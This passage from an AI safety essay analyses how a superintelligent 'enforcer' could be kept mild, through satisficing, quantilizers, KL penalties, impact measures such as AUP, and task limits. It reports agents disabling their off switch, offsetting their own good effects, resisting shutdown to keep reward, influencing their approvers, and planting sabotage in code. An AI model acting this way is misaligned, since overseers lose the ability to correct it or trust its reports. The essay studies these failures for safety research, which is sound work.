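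A threshold also has to cover a period of time, and the choice of period changes how strict the threshold is. If an enforcer has a 99% chance of success each year and the years are independent, its chance of success over a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 99% chance over a century, it needs 0.99^(1/100) each year, or about 99.99%, so it can accept a yearly risk of failure of only about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100.

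| Agreed standard | Chance of success needed each year | Resources needed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 99% each year | 99% | 0 |
| 90% over a century | 99.9% | about 9 |
| 99% over a century | 99.99% | about 99 |
| 99% over 1,000 years | 99.999% | about 990 |

The model assumes a 1% yearly risk with no enforcer, so an enforcer that did nothing would meet the standard in the first row. A standard that looks relaxed for one year fails over the long run, so an enforcer with a standard that works would be almost as demanding in any single year as a maximizer.

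Overseers also couldn't check whether the enforcer was meeting the standard. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 30,000 years without a violation to show that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000. They would have to rely on the enforcer's own estimates, and an enforcer that doubted those estimates would have a reason to aim for a lower risk than the standard required. If it thought its estimate might be ten times too low, it would aim for a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and acquire 999 units instead of 99.

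### Targets with an upper limit

Satisficing sets a minimum but no maximum. Another approach gives the agent a target range, called an aspiration. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each, where buying more fruit would not be better.

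Their agent has a model of its environment, with known probabilities for the outcomes of each action. At every step it can choose one action freely. It then works out which other actions to mix in, and how often, to keep the expected totals within the range, and it carries an updated range into the next step. Dima and colleagues proved that the expected totals will end up within the original target if that target is achievable and the method starts from suitable reference plans. Since the agent isn't maximizing, it has some freedom left, which designers can use to make it safer. For example, it could prefer actions that leave it less able to throw its environment into disorder if it malfunctioned. Dima and colleagues advise against pushing any such safety measure to its extreme, for the same reason they advise against maximizing the goal.

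Their method can also handle probabilities, such as "the chance of this event should be at most 1%". An enforcer's target could cover both its success and its size, such as at most a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic and at most 100,000 cameras. A plan with ten million cameras would then miss the target, however well it prevented pandemics. If no plan met both conditions, the designers would have to loosen one of them openly.

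This improves on satisficing, but the guarantee covers only averages. An enforcer with a 1% chance of installing ten million cameras and a 99% chance of installing none would install 100,000 on average. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the totals less variable, which would help. The guarantee also depends on the agent's model of the world, and an enforcer's model would be least reliable about hidden plots.

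An upper limit on success itself would be a mistake, because an enforcer might then pass up an easy chance to stop a plot if stopping it would push its success above the target range. In the version with a single measure, the agent offsets an action that overshoots the range with one that brings the result back down. A target that starts as "at least 99%" can also acquire an upper limit in later steps.

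### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed keeping an agent close to behavior that people already trust. The abstract of her 2016 paper, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that tries to win money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how often trusted human inspectors would take it in the same situation. It then ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks one at random, in proportion to its base probability.

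If q is 1%, a quantilizer acts roughly like the trusted inspectors in the best 1% of their decisions. If q is 100%, it simply imitates them, and as q approaches zero it turns into a maximizer. Quantilizing can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So if c is any cost that is never negative,

E[c | quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[c | base]

The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely fine, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing achieves a higher expected utility while giving the same guarantee no matter which actions are harmful or how harmful they are.

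Suppose trusted enforcers would seize power they hadn't been given in one of every million decisions. A quantilizer with q at 1% would then do so in at most one of every 10,000. For many kinds of harm, the true rate would be well below the bound, because harmful actions often don't score highly. But seizing power would usually help an enforcer prevent violations, so most power seizures would probably be in the top 1%, and the true rate would be close to the bound.

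If the chance of a seizure is 1 in 10,000 per decision, the chance of at least one is about 10% after 1,000 decisions and 63% after 10,000. At that rate, an enforcer making a million decisions a day would make about 100 seizures daily. To keep the total risk to 1% over a million decisions, the trusted enforcers' rate would have to be about one in ten billion. Testers would need some 30 billion decisions without a seizure to show a rate that low.

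The risk can grow even faster when a harm results from several decisions together. Suppose an enforcer can request a country's phone records, keep them after the investigation ends, and link them to its cameras, and the serious harm comes only from doing all three. If trusted enforcers take each step independently in one of every 1,000 decisions, they take all three in one of every billion cases. A quantilizer with q still at 1% that makes each decision separately could take each step up to once in ten, and all three up to once in 1,000, which is a million times as often.

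An enforcer could avoid this by quantilizing once, over a plan for its whole term, so that the factor of 100 applied only once. But nobody has watched trusted enforcers carry out thousands of century-long plans, and the factor limits good results as well as bad ones. In the resource model, the chance of a thousand years without a violation is less than 0.005% if there is no enforcer. If the base distribution were to do nothing, a single choice from the top 1% of plans would still leave that chance below 0.5%. Arbital makes the general objection that a quantilizer will fall short of good long-term results if they are very unlikely as things stand. A base distribution of competent enforcement would do better, but the designers would have to find one.

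### Where a trusted base could come from

Police forces, customs officers and weapons inspectors have made a vast number of enforcement decisions that a quantilizer could draw on, but these include illegal searches and mass surveillance. If one decision in 1,000 was an abuse of power, a quantilizer with q at 1% could abuse its power in up to one in ten of its decisions. Designers could remove the abuses they recognized, but they would then be relying on their own ability to recognize abuse, which a quantilizer was supposed to make unnecessary. Human records also contain no examples of some of the hardest decisions an enforcer would face, such as how to stop a rival superintelligence.

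A uniform base, which gives every possible action the same probability, would require no human records, but Turner and Tadepalli show that their results about power-seeking also cover quantilizers that use one.

Designers could also use a generative model, an AI trained to predict what trusted people would do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is pessimistic about this. The more powerful the model, the more its samples resemble the actions of very capable agents, some of which might be deceptive or have goals their developers did not intend. The guarantee then compares the enforcer with those agents instead of ordinary people. Quantilizing also adds little ability compared with using a bigger model. In a reply to a reader about Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs, an author at Forethought called the question of how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

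An imitation of trusted people can also fail in new situations. Developers often train language models to earn rewards while penalizing them for straying too far from a base model that only predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied whether this keeps an agent safe. They measured the distance by KL divergence, in units called nats. At a distance of ten nats, an agent can be certain to do something the base model would do only once in about 22,000 tries. A quantilizer with q at 1% uses about 4.6 nats per decision, so its total would pass ten nats on the third decision.

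An imitator cannot be sure what the people it copies would do in a situation it has never seen. A careful imitator therefore gives some probability to actions those people would never take, especially if the actions follow a simple pattern. An agent seeking reward can choose one of these patterns and still stay close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues proved that once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy that does this and earns nearly the maximum reward, no matter how safe the original people were. More training data barely helps, because simple new events keep occurring. An enforcer would encounter many of them, such as the first plot to use a new kind of laboratory robot.

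They also ran an experiment in which a language model, Mixtral, played a teacher and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned the teacher a neutral score of half the maximum every time. Switching to silence used most of the budget, and staying silent used little more. An AI judge preferred the original model's teaching to this agent's in 89% of comparisons, and to a 10-nat agent's in 85%. Lengthening the conversations without raising the total budget never made silence rarer, and with the 20-nat budget it made silence more frequent.

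The teacher's silence isn't power-seeking, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the full problem. But the result about length matters for an enforcer that would operate for decades. If it switched early to a simple policy such as "watch everyone", it could follow that policy from then on without straying much further from the base model.

Cohen and colleagues also describe an imitator that would avoid the problem. It considers every plausible account of how the trusted people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those accounts gives it. The probability left over is its chance of asking for help instead. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the trusted people. The imitator would ask for help less often over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and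 Cohen and colleagues expect that any such method could limit how far an AI outperforms humans. An enforcer's opponents could also slow it down by doing strange things until it had to stop and ask for help.

### Opponents who search harder

The designers of a mild enforcer could limit how hard it searches, but its opponents would be under no such limit. The quantilizer's bound limits the chance of brilliant actions as well as harmful ones. Suppose only one plan would stop a plot, and trusted enforcers would think of it once in a million tries. A quantilizer with q at 1% would choose that plan at most once in 10,000 tries. Plotters who knew the base distribution could also look for methods that even the best 1% of ordinary enforcement would miss.

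Randomness also has a benefit, because a plotter can prepare for an inspector who always comes on the first Monday of the month but not for one who comes unpredictably. This helps most with routine work such as inspections, where the base distribution already includes the right action and the enforcer only has to choose when and where to take it.

Arbital describes quantilizing as the best response to an opponent who secretly makes some actions very harmful, as long as ordinary behavior stays reasonably safe. Human plotters aren't bound by that condition. They can act after seeing how the enforcer behaves, or plant evidence that makes a harmless laboratory look dangerous, so that raiding it ranks in the top 1% of actions. *Embedded Agency* adds that such manipulation is hard to find in advance, because opponents have a reason to wait until testing is over.

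An enforcer therefore has to optimize hard enough to beat its opponents, but not so hard that it becomes dangerous. Marklund and colleagues studied agents that, like an enforcer, have a fixed goal about outcomes. They proved that, under their assumptions, a capable enough agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless its designers give it an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In one of their examples, an AI that manages a power grid's software reduces outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which risks a catastrophic blackout. But they also proved that an agent with the right amount of restraint can do better than one that acts without any information. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is encouraging because it suggests that a safe middle can exist.

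The theorem shows that a useful amount of restraint exists for some suitable goal, but it doesn't provide a way to find that amount or guarantee that the resulting agent could stop a determined opponent. Marklund and colleagues' results about catastrophe assume that learning how good one outcome is reveals little or nothing about most others, which may be too pessimistic for a mandate as short as an enforcer's. Still, an enforcer facing plotters with their own powerful AI would probably need to optimize harder than one facing a few amateurs, so the safe range could shrink as technology spreads.

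### Staying mild and giving power back

An enforcer that starts out mild may not stay that way. Stuart Armstrong made this point in the title of a 2011 post, "Satisficers want to become maximisers", which is listed on LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* page. A satisficer that can rewrite itself may find that becoming a maximizer meets its threshold. It could also stay as it is and build a maximizer. For example, an enforcer might tell a separate system to find as many hidden laboratories as possible. Giving that instruction might take very little effort, so a rule against working too hard would not prevent it. Arbital suggests that the rule should also count the optimization done by anything the agent builds.

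Writers disagree about whether quantilizers have the same problem. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Arbital considers it an important advantage that quantilizers are not indifferent between staying quantilizers and becoming maximizers. The bound suggests that both are partly right. If trusted enforcers almost never build a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so in any one decision, but nothing in its goal makes it avoid the choice. An enforcer makes many decisions, and building a maximizer once is enough to cause the problem. Designers could reduce this risk by preventing the enforcer from changing its own code or creating other agents, but proposals such as Neyman's require it to improve itself.

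Mildness would also have to apply to every part of the enforcer's work. According to Arbital's *Limited AGI*, designers would presumably have to counteract the pull towards more power and ability in many places. An enforcer might be mild in choosing its overall plan but still pick the most powerful option each time it bought computers or requested database access.

Even an agent that doesn't want power for itself can end up with an excess of it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) studies agents that try to increase people's power and usually, but not always, choose the better option. In one example, a robot opens boxes of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. The human can use some of the switches in every box, but fewer than half. The robot hands over the usable switches and moves on to the next box. It keeps the rest because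 handing them over would take time and wouldn't help the human. The robot therefore ends up with more power than the human, although it never uses that power.

If more and more of the switches could cause destruction, the robot would eventually stop opening boxes, because opening another would do the human more harm than good. But the less strictly it followed its own ranking of options, the more likely it would be to open another box by mistake, so in this case milder optimization makes overexpansion more likely.

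An enforcer could build up a surplus in the same way. After each investigation, it would hold cameras, access rights and records that it no longer needed, and returning them would take time that it could use for the next case. Neither a threshold nor a quantilizer gives it a reason to return them. Its designers would have to penalize it for keeping them.

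## Can an enforcer be penalized for side effects and still do its job?

A penalty for keeping unneeded cameras would be one kind of impact penalty, an amount that designers subtract from an agent's score for changing the world, or its own power, more than some baseline would. The baseline might be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Designers like the idea because they don't have to list every harm in advance. A robot carrying a box across a room would go around a vase, even if nobody had mentioned vases, because breaking it would be a change. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as getting an AI to do its task and "do nothing else", but they found it hard to turn this into a formula.

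A penalty for side effects should discourage an enforcer from acquiring surplus cameras and robots. But the enforcer exists to make the world turn out differently from the baseline.

### Measuring a change to the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the AI a score of the form

U = u − μ × R

Here u is the AI's score on its task, R is the size of its impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. They wanted u to have a maximum that the AI could easily get close to, so that doing its task slightly better could never make up for a huge impact. Their baseline is a world in which nobody switched the AI on. To measure R, they suggested choosing millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and comparing how likely each combination of values is with and without the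 AI. An AI that took over the world would change many of these facts.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by what the agent can no longer bring about:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states x. Reach(s, x) is a number from 0 to 1 measuring how easily the agent can get from the current state s to x, and Reach(b, x) is the same for the baseline state b. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases brings a larger penalty than breaking one. The penalty counts only losses of reachability, so gaining new options adds nothing to it.

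Krakovna and colleagues tested side-effect penalties in gridworlds, simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. They found that a poor choice of baseline, the state the penalty compares the world with, can cause bad behavior. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a conveyor-belt restaurant took a dish of sushi off the belt to stop a customer from eating it, which would have been irreversible. In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent never acted, some versions saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting. A "stepwise" baseline, under which the penalty compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both problems.

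### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) comes closer to measuring an enforcer's footprint, because it penalizes changes in the agent's own ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent a task and a set of auxiliary goals, which could be random and which it never had to achieve. Its reward for taking action a in state s was

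R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a proportion of the agent's present ability, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

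The vertical bars mean that the penalty is the same for gains in ability as for losses. Turner and colleagues penalized gains because an agent that its overseers are about to switch off would gain ability by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone would not deter this.

They tested the idea in five gridworlds, with versions that changed one design choice at a time:

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | AUP | Losses only | Never-acted baseline | Starting-state baseline |
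|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its own off switch | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

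AUP used thirty random auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough. The agent with no penalty learned by trial and error, while the other agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. A version of AUP that also learned by trial and error, without a model, disabled its off switch.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a much larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The researchers scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells unrelated to its task. In the most chaotic of four tasks, the AUP agent caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned 111% as much reward. In another task, AUP removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and in a third it removed 37% but earned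 less reward. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents both sets of experiments as evidence that AUP makes agents conservative and keeps their options open.

The vase test is the closest of these to enforcement because the agent has to prevent something. AUP passed it, but the vase wasn't a threat to the agent.

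### A laboratory about to succeed

Suppose a laboratory will finish building a rival superintelligence tomorrow, and today is the enforcer's last chance to stop it. If the enforcer does nothing, the rival will take over the enforcer's computers and robots. If it cuts off the laboratory's electricity, the world will stay much as it is. AUP rates cutting the electricity as having more impact than doing nothing, because it compares the enforcer with the powerless one it would otherwise have become. Most people would say that cutting the electricity has less impact.

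Suppose the enforcer earns a reward of 1 for stopping the laboratory, its total ability over all the auxiliary goals would then be 100, and λ is 0.67, the value in the gridworlds. Doing nothing scores 0.

| Ability left if the rival succeeds | Penalty divided by scale | Score for stopping the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 4 | −1.68 |
| 4 | 24 | −15.08 |

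The enforcer would act only if the rival would otherwise leave it with more than about 40 units, so it would stop mild threats and let the worst ones through.

Designers could raise the reward for stopping the laboratory to 17, which is enough even in the last row, but then the penalty would hardly restrain the enforcer anywhere else. Suppose it could double its ability by seizing a phone network, for a penalty of 0.67. With a reward of 1, the seizure would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than 67 percentage points, but with a reward of 17, about four points would be enough.

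This passivity comes from the same feature that made AUP agents accept shutdown in the gridworld. In both cases the agent could act to keep power it is about to lose. The formula doesn't account for who is taking the power away, so an enforcer that lets its overseers switch it off would also let a plotter do so.

An enforcer can reduce its penalty by acting early. If the laboratory needs another month, the penalty for stopping it today is small, because an enforcer that waited a day could still act tomorrow. The agent that learned without a model disabled its off switch through the same loophole. In an example from Turner and colleagues, disabling the switch one step early incurs a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their discount rate γ of 0.996. Looking further ahead closes the loophole, but it also brings back the full penalty for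 stopping the laboratory.

Relative reachability has the opposite flaw. It penalizes only losses, and the enforcer would lose more by letting the rival win, so it could stop the laboratory with almost no penalty. It could also do a great deal of damage without being penalized. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee on the seat. Likewise, an enforcer that wrecked a city's electricity grid to stop the laboratory would incur no penalty for that damage if the rival would have destroyed the grid anyway.

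Schimpf and Fluri found in *Open problems in negative side effect minimization* that relative reachability, AUP and a related method based on future tasks don't distinguish good large impacts from bad ones. They thought this mattered if people expect an aligned AI, one that shares human goals, to guard humanity against other AIs. Most enforcer proposals would give an aligned AI that role.

### Other baselines

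Inaction is an odd baseline for measuring the side effects of a system that has to keep acting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that it suits a cleaning robot but not the driver of a car on a highway. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and other researchers explain that their baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. Its purpose is to avoid penalizing the agent for events it didn't cause, which would give it a reason to interfere with them. Leaving such events alone is appropriate for a household robot, but an enforcer's job is to interfere with some of them.

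If side effects were measured against the state of the world on the enforcer's first day, stopping the laboratory would incur little penalty, since the present world contains no rival. But the enforcer would also have a reason to prevent every other lasting change, as it did with the sushi. A powerful enforcer might block new medicines, companies or countries, none of which its mandate mentions. Arbital's *Low impact* describes more extreme versions, such as an AI that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to how it would otherwise have been.

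If the baseline is instead a world in which the enforcer never existed, the difference between the real world and the baseline grows with each success. Suppose the enforcer stops a pandemic that would have killed ten million people. Those people are alive in the real world and dead in the baseline, so the enforcer could reduce its measured impact by causing ten million other deaths. Arbital gives a similar example, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate constant. A standing mandate discourages the enforcer from releasing the virus later, because it would lose its reward. The mandate doesn't discourage other forms of offsetting unless it prohibits them too.

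Designers could reward the enforcer for every moment the prohibited thing hasn't happened, with a reward large enough to outweigh any gain from undoing its work. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent with such a reward has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it keeps receiving reward after the task is done. They add that a high enough reward could also make the agent ignore harmful consequences of its success.

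The stepwise baseline removes the reason to offset, which is a problem when an enforcer finishes an investigation. If it still holds extra cameras, doing nothing means keeping them, so AUP doesn't penalize keeping them. It does penalize returning them, because that lowers the enforcer's ability. Lindner and colleagues point out that some offsetting is good. In their example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it behind itself so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. Returning the cameras would be good offsetting of the same kind.

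A better baseline might be an accepted way of doing the job. An enforcer could compare its plan with what a competent inspectorate would do under the same law, which might be to alert the overseers, ask for a warrant and send a team. It would then be penalized for tapping a whole country's phones but not for ordinary enforcement. Lindner and colleagues think experts could design a safe baseline in some cases, though it takes time and isn't always feasible. The method has the same weakness as a quantilizer's trusted base, since nobody has an accepted procedure for stopping a superintelligence. If ordinary procedure would fail to stop the laboratory, stopping it again counts as a large departure from the baseline.

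### Exempting the result

Another fix is to leave the intended result out of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein showed how to do this for an AI that gives stock tips. Its owners promise to announce that the advice was good if their fortune grows tenfold within a year. The penalty then depends on how much a world where the AI advised them and they made the announcement differs from one where they had no AI, got lucky and made the same announcement. The AI isn't penalized for making its owners rich, but it would be penalized for taking over the stock exchange, because that wouldn't happen if they had simply been lucky.

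An enforcer could use a similar comparison. Its overseers would announce at the end of each year that nobody had built an unauthorized superintelligence. The penalty would depend on how much the actual world differed from one with no enforcer where the laboratory happened to fail, perhaps because its funding collapsed. Stopping the laboratory would then incur a small penalty, while building a worldwide camera network would incur a large one. I think this is the most promising repair for a single, well-defined threat.

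Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the comparison works only if the good result had a reasonable chance of happening without the enforcer. In the resource model, a century without an enforcer has a 37% chance of passing with no violation, so the lucky world is quite ordinary. For a thousand years, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. If a laboratory is one day from success, the most likely world in which it fails without the enforcer may be one with a war or an earthquake, which would be a bad standard for the enforcer to match.

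It is also hard to decide which consequences of a task to exempt from the penalty. Arbital points out that if everything that follows from completing the task were exempt, an AI could paint a car with pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves. An enforcer could likewise stop the laboratory with a computer virus that spreads to every data center on Earth, and the damage would be exempt. Arbital suggests exempting only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Job losses at the laboratory would then be exempt, because most ways of closing it cause them, while shutting down the world's computers would be penalized. But if most effective ways of closing laboratories also give the enforcer more surveillance, the extra surveillance would be exempt too.

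Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a different solution for a single act that must have a large impact. A low-impact AI wouldn't aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, because saving the planet is an enormous impact. They imagined two AIs, one supplying the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each acts as if the other were switched off and the laser would therefore miss, so each can give the correct coordinate and still count as low-impact. This fails if the AIs can observe that both are running. An enforcer has to monitor its surroundings constantly, so the method might suit one prepared strike but not ongoing enforcement.

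### Counting only gains in power

Designers could penalize only increases in the enforcer's power, as a later variant of AUP does. This doesn't solve the laboratory case if the baseline is still inaction, because an enforcer that survives has far more power than one that a rival has defeated.

The penalty could instead be measured against a fixed allowance, such as the required footprint that the authorities have agreed. The enforcer could use its allowance to stop the laboratory without penalty, but would be penalized for every unit above it for as long as it kept that unit. This would give it a reason to return extra cameras after an investigation, which the stepwise baseline does not. For an enforcer, this is better than a general penalty for changing the world.

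The penalty still leaves several problems. An enforcer could flatten a neighborhood without becoming more powerful, so the mandate would need separate rules about harm. If dangerous technology became cheaper, as Goertzel expected, the allowance would have to rise, and the enforcer would have a reason to persuade the authorities to raise it. The enforcer's power relative to everybody else would grow each time it disabled a rival, even if it never acquired another robot. The penalty also gives it no reason to accept shutdown, since it can stay on without exceeding the allowance.

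### The price of surveillance

A penalty also has to give a weight to each kind of power, which is particularly hard for surveillance. Copying everybody's messages changes almost nothing in the physical world. It leaves the air pressure in Dhaka the same and makes no state harder to reach. Armstrong and Levinstein considered measuring impact by how much evidence a later observer would need to detect that the AI had ever been active. Under that measure, a secret wiretap could be penalized less than an open inspection, although the inspection is the one that people can challenge in court.

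AUP does better in principle, because knowing people's secrets helps with many goals, including blackmail. How much better depends on the auxiliary goals, and random goals about arrangements of objects might hardly involve secrets. Penalties based on simple counts also go wrong. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that is penalized for the weight of its waste and so switches to a process that produces less waste, most of it toxic. An enforcer penalized for each camera might install fewer cameras and put them in bedrooms instead of loading docks. To avoid this, designers would have to decide how bad each kind of watching is, which is the kind of judgment that impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

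The overall strength of the penalty matters just as much. In the resource model, that strength corresponds to the price c. Setting c to 1 kept the enforcer at 99 units when the loss V from each violation was 10,000. If V were a million, c would have to be 100 to keep it there. Designers who don't know how much loss the enforcer assigns to a violation can't know how strong a penalty will contain it.

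Designers might start with a very high penalty for side effects and lower it until the enforcer does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might produce no action at all, and the next might skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. There might also be no safe range. If people learn that the AI has acted, the news alone could affect politics and the economy, so the AI would have to do nothing or have a large impact.

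Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language models and automated this adjustment. Several weaker models score each proposed action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action. The penalty's strength increases after a harmful action and decreases slightly after a harmless one. They proved that the long-run rate of harm approaches a level no higher than a target the designers choose, even if an adversary picks the situations.

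One test of this control used 300 programming problems and a coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to add security flaws. With no penalty, 55% of the chosen solutions were sabotaged and the agent solved 29% of the problems. With a 5% sabotage target, the sabotage rate was 5.0% and the agent solved 14.3%, compared with 12% for always taking the cautious option. The control met its target but lost most of the benefit of having a stronger agent.

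The guarantee requires a baseline action that never does harm and somebody to observe the harm after each action. An enforcer meets neither condition, because its inaction can be catastrophic and its worst abuses might stay secret. Overman and Bayati also say that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The method learns from failures, so it would tighten an enforcer's penalty only after the enforcer had seized something.

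*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a milder trade-off in a test where language-model agents could do each other favors, some of which could harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the share of risky favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of favors granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of errors from earlier actions seemed to help agents choose safer ways of doing a favor instead of refusing it. An enforcer could get a similar report if a raid cut off a hospital's electricity, but no automatic test reports a loss of privacy.

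### A command to minimize disruption

Alignment researchers have discussed a command that combines an enforcer's job with an impact penalty. Under it, an AI would give somebody the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, disrupt the status quo as little as possible, and interpret the command as the speaker intends.

No one now has that ability, so an AI that provided it would change the status quo a great deal, however quietly it acted. Arbital similarly argues that using an AI to prevent a later AI catastrophe would have a "very vast impact" on galaxies that the catastrophe would otherwise have consumed. An AI that took the penalty literally might choose a plan less likely to work, since a failed plan would leave the future closer to its default.

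The least disruptive way for the enforcer to carry out its command might be to hide a switch in every advanced chip. Nobody would notice any change until the switch's owner used it, but the owner would already have something close to a decisive strategic advantage over anyone who depended on those chips. AUP might not penalize this, because it measures the AI's own ability, and the switch would give power to the AI's overseers.

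Most of the command's safety therefore comes from the request to interpret it as intended. An AI that could do this reliably would know that the speaker didn't want hidden switches, and would hardly need the instruction about disruption. Without that ability, it might satisfy that instruction in a way the speaker would hate.

### Using the measure to alert overseers

Impact measures could still be useful if a high score made the enforcer ask for permission. Arbital proposes this as a fallback, in which the AI would report every large expected impact to its operators in order of size. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. In the laboratory case, the enforcer would report that cutting off the electricity had an enormous score. The overseers could judge that this large impact is a good one, which the formula can't do,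 and approve it within minutes.

The overseers would have to answer quickly, and they could answer well only if the enforcer's report was honest. Arbital warns that an AI that needs approval for large impacts may try to influence the people who grant that approval. Overseers could also miss gradual growth. An enforcer that grew by 1% a month would more than triple in size in ten years. The report would therefore have to include the enforcer's total footprint as well as the effect of its next action, and the overseers would need a way to check that total without relying on the enforcer's own figures.

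## Would limits on task, time and resources hold?

Overseers would have less to check if designers gave the enforcer limited pieces of work, with deadlines and budgets, instead of a standing order to prevent something. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, Yudkowsky defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort.

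Limited effort is the hardest condition to meet. In a Disney cartoon, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it pours in water until the workshop floods. Yudkowsky supposes instead that the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm and 0 otherwise. This goal covers one cauldron, ends at 1pm and has a maximum that a few buckets would reach. It still isn't a task, because it doesn't limit effort. The broomstick, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, can never be entirely sure that it has succeeded, so another bucket always raises its expected utility a little.

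A satisficing broomstick, which accepted any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, could fill the cauldron and stop. Yudkowsky thinks this probably counts as a task. But like any satisficer, the broomstick could also choose a plan that floods the workshop, and its goal would not rule out destroying the world after the one o'clock deadline.

### Breaking enforcement into tasks

"Prevent engineered pandemics" is too open-ended to be a task. It covers the whole planet and never ends, and a little more effort could always reduce the risk further. "Check these 500 synthetic DNA orders by Friday, and be at least 95% sure of each verdict" could be a task, because the AI would have a fixed list of orders and would finish on Friday. An enforcer could work through a series of such jobs that its overseers assign.

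Modest tasks can add up to strong enforcement. Suppose a plot has to get past a check on DNA orders, a check on equipment sales and a laboratory inspection, each of which catches 95% of plots. If the checks fail independently, only one plot in 8,000 gets past all three, even though no AI aimed to catch more than 95%. But plotters would make the failures less independent, because a group that found a way around all three checks could use it again.

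Somebody still has to choose the tasks. Even perfect checks on DNA orders won't stop plotters who steal machines that make DNA. If human overseers write each week's list of tasks, the outcome goal of preventing pandemics stays with them, and the AI has no use for cameras that its current task doesn't need. But people may be too slow to update the list if a laboratory is a day away from building a superintelligence. If they let another AI write the list and judge that AI by whether pandemics happen, it has an outcome goal, and it can pursue that goal through the AIs that carry out the checks.

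### Side constraints and a utilitarianism of rights

Overseers could instead keep one enforcer but have it respond to violations rather than try to minimize them. The philosophical basis for this comes from Nozick, who popularized the night-watchman state. He contrasted two ways of taking rights seriously. One aims to minimize the total number of violations, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights". The other treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal.

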